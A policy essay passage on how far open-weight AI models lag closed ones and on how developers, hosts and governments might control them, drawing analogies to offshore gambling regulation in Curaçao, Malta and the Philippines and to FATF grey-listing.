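*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

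Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher on this index than Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to withhold from foreigners. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so less than five months after the order, foreigners could download a model with greater general ability than one they had briefly been forbidden to use.

But the government was worried about hacking, where open models are further behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

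Despite that headline, it is unclear whether the overall gap is closing. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and its *Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. These estimates could be too high or too low. Raschka notes that companies may have had better closed models for months before releasing them, which would make the true lag longer. The length of the lag is also a poor guide to whether the open model is already good enough to be dangerous.

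### What it costs to run a very large model

The best open models are too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced groups, which can afford the computing power and expertise.

Renting the hardware is much cheaper than buying it. If each parameter takes up 4 bits, a common way of saving memory, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on 18 chips, which in practice means three servers with eight chips each. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip an hour, those servers cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day, which a criminal group could afford. Their 24 chips are also far below the threshold of about 760 in the American rule of November 2026 on renting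 chips to Chinese companies.

### Who can still control a published model

| Point of control | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Test the model, leave dangerous material out of its training, delay or cancel publication | Depends on the developer or its home government |
| Hosting site | Remove the files and altered versions of them | Existing copies keep working |
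| Rented compute | Check customers, filter requests, keep records | Small rentals attract little attention, and some users own their hardware |
| Deployer | Follow rules on use, under threat of inspections and fines | Criminals and private users stay outside the rules |
| User | Face prosecution for misuse | Usually comes after the harm, and the user may be abroad |

The original release is the most valuable of these because every later copy depends on it. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for deciding when to release its models' parameters (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The company will test each model without the filters that protect its online service, looking for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will then compare the model with competing models.

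- A model weaker than the best existing open model needs only to pass the ordinary safety tests.
- A model that matches or beats the best open model, but not the best closed ones, needs further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee.
- A model that matches the best closed ones also needs evidence of a wide margin between its remaining risk and the company's limits.

This policy is serious on paper, but it is voluntary, and its tiers are relative. A model can land in the lowest tier because a competitor has already published something more dangerous. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. Tse and colleagues make the related point that several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add an unacceptable amount.

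Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe one method that significantly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Filtering is poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and it cannot stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document to work from.

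Governments have so far mostly left these decisions to developers. In August 2026 the White House gave American companies a framework for testing powerful models before release. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, testing was voluntary and the framework left out American open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press opposed banning open models but objected to this exemption, because publishing a model does not reduce its risks. American law may also limit what the government can require. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, which the US Constitution protects.

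China has more power over its developers. In July 2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same month, President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI while calling for security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

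A hosting site can remove a model's files after publication, which makes them harder for casual users to find. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted the files on a file-sharing network, where a removal notice to any one website had little effect.

Companies that run open models for other people are a more promising target for regulation. Many users prefer to pay for this service instead of managing dozens of chips themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A government could require these companies to filter requests and check the identity of large customers, which would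 restore some of the control lost when the models were published. These rules would do little to stop someone who rents chips and runs a model themselves to avoid the filter.

Deployers are easier to reach, since most of them are ordinary businesses. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that American officials considered several measures short of a ban to discourage companies from using Chinese models, including security warnings and limits on government purchases. The government had still not imposed a ban by October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Even a ban would mainly have affected companies with something to lose, such as banks, which would have deleted models like Kimi while fraudsters kept their copies.

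### Licences that exclude Europeans

A developer can also publish a model for everyone except the residents of a strict jurisdiction. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, grant no rights to people who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. They may still use products that others build with the models. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea.

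*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats licences as the legal layer of control over published models, alongside safety documents and rules on acceptable use. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, which may deter a large European company. But a European who ignores the licence can download the same files from an American website or get a copy from someone else, and the developer has little reason to sue an individual such as a student in Lyon.

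The exclusion protects the developer more than it protects Europeans. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer that clearly excludes the EU is not responsible under the AI Act if another company builds the model into a product and sells it there. The other company takes on the duties of the model's provider instead. This gives that company a strong reason to choose a different model, but if it goes ahead, it must test a model that it did not train and may know little about how it works.

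An offshore casino that turned away European players would have left the European market. A developer whose licence excludes Europeans leaves that market only formally, because any European willing to break the terms can still download the model, and so can anyone elsewhere who wants to attack Europe.

### How much leakage is too much?

Gambling regulators can tolerate some leakage because most of the harm falls on people who choose to play and their families. A rule that removes 90% of offshore play may therefore remove most of the harm offshore sites do to residents. This assumes the remaining players resemble the ones who stopped, and they may not. In Norway, foreign sites have little more than a third of the online casino market but account for nearly two-thirds of first-time helpline calls about online casinos. Callers are a small and unusual group, but these figures suggest a channelling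 rate can make a policy look more protective than it is.

Some harms from AI, like those of gambling, fall mainly on the user. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a rule that moves nine-tenths of its users to a safer service prevents about nine-tenths of the injuries. The most severe harms fall on other people. A virus designed with an AI model in a country without safety laws could kill people elsewhere who have never used AI, even if their own country's safety laws are excellent. For harms like these, whether anyone in the world can still cause them matters more than how many residents obey the rule.

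Leakage through users also differs from leakage through developers. If 100,000 people have a dangerous open model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the chance that at least one does is 9.5% a year. A rule that persuaded a random 90% of them to delete the model would cut the risk to 1.0%. In practice, the people who deleted it would be the law-abiding ones, who were never going to cause a disaster, so the risk might stay close to 9.5%.

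### Twenty developers

The same reasoning applies to accidents at the companies that build the models. Suppose that twenty developers each have a 1% chance of causing a severe accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ = 18.2%

Now a group of governments adopts a safety rule that eliminates the risk from the eighteen developers it covers. The other two stay outside and keep their 1% risk, so the chance of an accident falls to 2.0%. The rule covers 90% of developers and removes about 89% of the risk.

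The result is much worse if the two developers outside the rule are the careless ones, with a 5% risk each. The chance of an accident is then 9.8%. This should be compared with 24.7%, the risk without any rule, rather than with 18.2%, because the two careless developers raise the starting risk. The same 90% coverage therefore removes only about 60% of the risk.

| Invented scenario | Chance of an accident in one year | Over five years |
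|---|---|---|
| No rule, twenty developers at 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| Two outside the rule, at 1% each | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| No rule, eighteen at 1% and two at 5% | 24.7% | 75.8% |
| Two outside the rule, at 5% each | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| Six outside the rule, at 5% each | 26.5% | 78.5% |

The last row shows how the rule could backfire. Four of the covered developers move out of reach and become as careless as the two already there. The risk is then slightly higher than with no rule, even though fourteen developers still obey. Such a move would be very expensive for frontier developers, but a rule might have a similar effect by shifting customers and investment to careless companies.

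Several assumptions make the rule look better than a real one would. No rule reduces a developer's risk to zero. If this one only halved the risk from the eighteen developers, and the two careless ones stayed outside it, the total would be 17.5% instead of 9.8%. Accidents may also be linked, for example because several companies use the same flawed safety method. The total risk would then be lower than the formula gives, but one mistake could cause several accidents.

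The example also assumes that all developers are equally capable. Suppose the two outside the rule are four months behind and cannot cause a severe accident until they catch up. They would then be dangerous for only eight months of the first year, and the risk that year would be 6.6% instead of 9.8%. From the second year it would rise to 9.8%, unless somebody had used the extra time to reduce the danger. If defences built in those four months cut each careless developer's annual risk from 5% to 2%, the combined risk would be about 4% a year.

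### The case for covering most developers

On these numbers, even the bad version of partial coverage prevents most accidents. A vaccine that prevented 60% of deaths would still be worth using. The developers the rule covers probably also include those with the most compute, so the rest of the world gets a warning before the same abilities appear in a model that anyone can download.

Companies have already used such a lead to defend themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a few partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and that OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The partners could look for weaknesses in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. If open models are about six months behind in hacking, that gives companies useful time to fix the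 most important weaknesses.

Safety practices can also spread to developers that a rule does not cover. DeepSeek's policy lists the same four dangers that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out. The EU may have influenced DeepSeek, which has European users, but Chinese safety frameworks list very similar dangers, so the overlap is weak evidence of EU influence.

### The case that partial coverage burdens the careful

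A rule that covers only willing companies slows them down without restraining their least careful competitors. On 13 June 2026, the day after the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it. According to Lawfare, Z.ai marketed it by promising that companies in any country could download it and run it on their own hardware. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, but the order gave foreign customers a good reason to want it.

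A delay also uses up the lead that is supposed to make partial coverage worthwhile. If a safety rule delayed every closed model by three months and Moonshot kept up its pace, Kimi would match the best closed models on Raschka's measure. The world's most capable model could then be one that nobody can withdraw. Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when so much innovation spreads through open releases.

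How quickly the closed models' lead would shrink depends largely on whether open developers would keep up their pace. Some may learn from closed models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Zhou reports that Anthropic complained in October of industrial-scale distillation attempts. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, delaying closed models would also delay open ones, and the lead would shrink more slowly. Nobody outside these companies knows how much they rely on it.

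The case for partial coverage is therefore strongest where a few months are enough to prepare a defence. Software companies can often fix a known flaw within weeks, although many of their customers take much longer to install the fix. Biology is harder, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than the current lag. A better defence there may be to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, a measure Tse and colleagues include among the ways a society can protect itself. Those checks work whichever model an attacker used, unless the attacker can order the DNA from a country that does not require them.

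## Getting host states to cooperate

If the host state will stop an offshore company, the market state has little need to block payments or websites. Police in the Dominican Republic helped the United States in this way in 2007 by arresting the founder of BetonSports. The argument's fourth premise is that such help will be rare, because a host state collects fees and gains jobs while most of the harm falls on people in other countries. In recent years Curaçao, Malta and the Philippines have each had to decide whether to keep protecting that income.

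### Curaçao and the Dutch loans

Curaçao, a self-governing Caribbean island within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, used to leave most gambling licensing to a few private companies, which held "master licences" and sold other companies permission to operate. According to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Overhauls Gambling Regulation After Years of Criticism* (2025), the system let thousands of betting sites run with minimal oversight. The master licence holders had little reason to be strict, since they earned money from the casinos they were supposed to supervise.

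The pandemic gave the Dutch government leverage over Curaçao, which needed money after tourism collapsed. Thomas-Akoo reports that in 2020 the Netherlands tied its relief package to structural reforms, including an agreement to clean up gambling. Curaçao's parliament did not approve the gambling reform until December 2024. The vote was 13 to six, amid doubts about whether the government would ever receive the revenue its finance minister promised (Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao's Parliament Approves New Gambling Law* (2024)).

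The new law, which took effect on 24 December 2024, ended the master licences and gave an independent regulator the power to license and supervise operators. HBN Law & Tax's *The National Ordinance on Games of Chance* (2024) also lists requirements for "economic substance". Such rules generally require a company to do some real work where it holds its licence, rather than just keep a postal address there. This could also help market states, because the local regulator can reach staff and records on the island.

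Dutch ministers welcomed the law but warned that its success would depend on how well Curaçao carried it out (Curaçao Chronicle, *Netherlands Welcomes Curaçao's New Gambling Legislation but Stresses Effective Implementation*, 2025). They were mainly concerned about money laundering and organised crime. Norway instead wants host states to have casinos turn Norwegians away, and a casino that follows every rule in Curaçao can still be unlawful in Norway.

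Operators that disliked the new terms could take a licence elsewhere. Some went to Anjouan, an island in the Comoros where licences are cheaper and quicker to get. The number that moved is uncertain, partly because a casino can change its licence while keeping the same name, website and players.

### Malta's shield against foreign judgments

Malta, by contrast, did not cooperate. Players in Austria and Germany had been suing Maltese-licensed casinos to recover their losses, arguing that their contracts were invalid because the casinos had no local licence. EU countries normally enforce each other's civil judgments, so a player who won a case in Vienna should have been able to collect in Malta.

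In June 2023 the Maltese parliament added Article 56A, also known as Bill 55, to its Gaming Act. The article requires Maltese courts to refuse to enforce foreign judgments against licensed operators over services that Maltese law allows. The courts have applied it, and Mizzi (2026), in *Maltese Court refuses recognition of Austrian gambling judgment*, describes one refusal as part of a consistent approach to Austrian gambling judgments.

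EU law lets a country refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with its public policy, and Malta relies on this exception. The Malta Gaming Authority's *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A* denies that the article is a blanket ban and says it only confirms a long-standing policy. The European Commission disagrees and has opened infringement proceedings.

Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who gives non-binding opinions to the EU's top court, also rejected Malta's view in April 2026. He thought the court should decline to answer the Austrian request for procedural reasons, but that if it did answer, it should find Article 56A contrary to EU law (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026)). According to Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure*, he found that Article 56A seemed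 designed mainly to protect an "essential" industry, and that economic interests alone could not justify it.

Three other rulings in 2026 made it easier to pursue the operators without Malta's help.

- In *Wunner*, the court held that players can rely on their own country's law when they sue the directors of an unlicensed foreign operator for damages.
- In case C-440/23, a resident of Germany had played online slots with two Maltese-licensed operators between 2019 and 2021 (ECIJA's *Case CJEU C-440/23 on cross* (2026)). The court accepted that Germany could restrict such games and that players could claim refunds. Playing on a site with a licence from another EU country was not in itself an abuse of rights, as Mondaq's *CJEU rules member states can restrict cross border online gambling* explains.
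- In *Mr Green*, the court considered orders that freeze a debtor's bank accounts across the EU. A creditor must show that the matter is urgent, and the court held that judges may take Article 56A into account when they decide this (Degiorgio, in *Maltese legislation prohibiting the enforcement of foreign judgments is a relevant factor*).

Malta's law may therefore make it easier to freeze an operator's money in other countries. The Maltese regulator called *Wunner* "definitely impactful" but not unexpected, according to Malta Business Weekly's *Walls closing in on Bill 55*. Operators have had little reason to leave a host that protects them, although their directors now face more risk from foreign courts.

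Malta was much more cooperative about money laundering. In June 2021 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets rules against financial crime, put it on a public list of countries with weak controls. Malta made the changes the FATF wanted and left the list within a year. Malta protected its income both by complying with the FATF and by not enforcing Austrian judgments. The listing threatened every Maltese bank and company with foreign customers, and enforcing the judgments would have hurt its gambling industry, which makes up roughly a tenth of the economy.

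### The Philippines bans its own licensees

The Philippines began licensing offshore gambling companies in 2016. Most of their customers were in mainland China, where gambling is illegal. China asked the Philippines to ban the companies in 2019, but President Rodrigo Duterte refused because he wanted the revenue.

Crime inside the Philippines turned the government against offshore gambling companies. In March 2024 police raided a compound in Bamban, north of Manila, where they freed hundreds of workers and found evidence of human trafficking and online fraud. A Senate inquiry examined the links between the compound and the town's mayor. The finance department estimated the industry's net cost to the country at about 100 billion pesos ($1.7 billion) a year. In July President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. ordered the companies to close by the end of the year, and a 2025 law made the ban permanent.

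The Philippines was also on the FATF's list, from 2021 to February 2025, and officials worried that offshore gambling was keeping it there. This concern probably strengthened the case for a ban, but the raids had made the industry politically indefensible anyway.

Some operators split into smaller groups and stayed in the country illegally. Others moved to Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime warned in 2025 that the criminal groups behind the compounds were spreading to new countries, including Timor-Leste. Cambodia had announced a ban on online gambling in 2019, also after Chinese pressure, and many compounds there had turned to fraud. When a host state with weak police bans gambling, operators can lose their licences and still stay in business.

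All three governments acted in their own interest, and harm to foreigners alone was not enough to move any of them. The fourth premise is therefore right about motives but wrong as a general rule. A market state can expect help when it controls something the host needs, or when the host's own residents begin to suffer.

### How blacklisting works

The FATF can press many host states at once. The G7 countries set it up in 1989. It cannot fine anyone, but it publishes 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers, and experts from other countries assess how well each country follows them. A country that agrees to fix serious gaps goes on the "grey list" and must meet agreed deadlines under closer monitoring (FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026)). The "black list" is for the most dangerous cases, which in February 2026 were North Korea, Iran and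 Myanmar.

Private companies impose most of the punishment for grey-listing. A bank in London that receives a payment from a grey-listed country may ask for more documents, delay the payment or turn the customer away. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries have a reason to make changes because they can get off the list. In June 2026 the FATF removed Algeria and Namibia and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

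The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but these figures mostly describe laws on paper. The FATF's own 2022 review found that nearly all the countries it had assessed were, at best, moderately effective at getting private companies to prevent money laundering. An AI blacklist could have the same weakness, with host states passing model laws without hiring anyone to enforce them.

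The FATF's grey list of February 2026 had 22 jurisdictions on it (reproduced in Prabhu Bank, 2026). They included Kuwait, Monaco, Vietnam and Bulgaria, but no major power. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners are building a large computing cluster, was on the list from 2022 to 2024, so grey-listing can work on a rich country. It has never worked on the United States, although assessors gave the country the lowest possible rating in 2016 for its rules on identifying the owners of companies. That one failure was not enough to put the United States on the list, because the FATF lists countries for their overall record.

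### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach to AI, replacing the informal caution of banks with trade restrictions. The proposal does not cover military AI.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating advanced AI.
2. A new International AI Organization checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
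3. It certifies the countries that pass. National regulators, not the organisation, supervise the companies.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those countries.

For example, the standards might require licences for developers, for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. These numbers are illustrative, but thresholds like these are hard to choose. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, so a data centre too small to need a licence could still train a model that needs one. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could measure a data centre's total computing power instead of counting chips.

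Certifying countries has a precedent in aviation. If the US aviation regulator finds that another country does not supervise its airlines to international standards, it can bar those airlines from American airports. This puts pressure on the foreign government because even its careful airlines lose their American routes. But as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, an AI service can reach its users without passing through customs, unlike an aircraft, which has to land where inspectors can see it.

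The main incentive to join is access to markets and chips. A small country could also ask the international organisation to inspect its AI companies, which would cost less than building its own regulator. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that governments don't leave enforcement to others. A country that kept selling chips to a haven would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would go ahead unless governments organised to avoid it.

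This makes the system stronger while it lasts but more vulnerable to the loss of an important member. A country that exported heavily to the departing member would have to choose between that trade and its certificate, and several such countries might leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of exits.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce. Developers now use AI to write much ordinary software, so customs officers would have to find out whether, for example, the code in a car's brakes was written with help from an uncertified country's model. A ban on AI services alone would be simpler and would probably exert most of the same commercial pressure.

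Anyone who inspects a frontier developer closely may learn its secrets, so the proposal leaves inspection to the developer's home government. Other countries would have to trust American officials to be strict with American companies, and the organisation could check only whether the system as a whole seemed to work.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* suggests a looser arrangement, in which countries recognise each other's safety standards and developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained and tested a model. A careful developer in a country with weak rules could use these records to prove that it had trained and tested its model properly, which it could not do if only countries were certified. But the country itself would lose little by keeping its rules weak.

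### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Nothing like this organisation existed in late 2026. The closest thing to an agreement was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The first signatories were the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). A later list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

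The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and mechanisms for shutting models down. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no deadlines and, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The developers of the leading Chinese open-weight models are also missing from the lists of signatories.

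According to one passage, laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Such laws would also need courts in other countries to enforce the resulting judgments. A victim in one country could win a judgment against a developer in another and still collect nothing if the developer's home courts refused to enforce it. Malta's law refuses enforcement of foreign gambling judgments even though Malta belongs to the EU, which has a common court.

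Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), though he cannot oblige any government to join one. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI systems must also be accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

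| Arrangement | Standards | Who checks | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | 40 recommendations | Experts from other countries | Wary banks, less foreign capital |
| Certification proposal | Minimum rules for national regulators | A new international organisation | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| Paris Call | A framework still to be written | National authorities and outside evaluators | None |
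| UN proposal | Still to be agreed | Independent oversight, not yet defined | None so far |

Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Donors could use these pools as an incentive by offering access only to countries that adopt safety rules, much as the Netherlands attached conditions to its loans. This would be easier to defend than a blacklist, although a country that wanted chips for its hospitals might reasonably resent the conditions.

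### A haven without chips

A small state cannot attract frontier training just by passing a permissive law, because the governments that control chip exports could block sales to it. It can still host services that run on a few servers, or register their owners, as the British Virgin Islands did for Clothoff's operator.

The number of possible hosts matters as much as their attitude. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of cooperating, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) if fifty states could host a service, but 23% if only five could. Almost any country can host a nudify site, so persuading one host after another will probably move such sites without eliminating them. Diplomacy has a much better chance of working for frontier training, which few countries can host.

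Some small havens also depend on a larger state. The British Virgin Islands were on the FATF's grey list in February 2026, and Britain, which is responsible for their foreign affairs, could press them to act against nudify companies. The companies might re-register elsewhere within days, as casinos did after Curaçao's reform. But each move costs them money, and a cooperative host state can hand over the owners' names before the companies leave.

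### When the host is a major power

The most capable developers are in the United States and China, and nobody can make either country's budget depend on AI safety rules. The penalties in the certification proposal would also work badly against these two countries. The United States controls much of the chip supply, so it would be imposing the export ban rather than facing it. China already faces American restrictions on advanced chips, so a threat to withhold them is much less effective.

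That leaves the import ban. If the United States failed to qualify, certified countries would have to stop using Claude and ChatGPT, which their own companies now rely on, and expect American tariffs in return. The EU might accept those consequences to restrict one dangerous model, but it seems very unlikely to give up all American AI over Congress's failure to pass a licensing law.

Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over nuclear power or aviation. Nuclear states all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which made it easier to agree on inspections. But Trager and colleagues also see a common interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping smaller groups from threatening the major powers, for instance with openly published models. An agreement limited to that danger would be more realistic than a complete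 set of safety standards. The United States and China might agree not to publish models that greatly help people make biological weapons, while still competing over everything else.

A major power may also change its rules because the harm reaches its own people, as the Philippines did. But the American order on Fable 5 targeted only foreigners. A permissive power that becomes worried may protect itself first and leave other countries with the same risks and less access to the technology.

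If the United States and China agreed on a rule, smaller host states would find it hard to resist, since most get their chips or best models from one of the two. In late 2026 there was little sign of such an agreement. Leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of frontier AI on 21 September (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*), but the agreement President Trump reached with AI executives that month relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).
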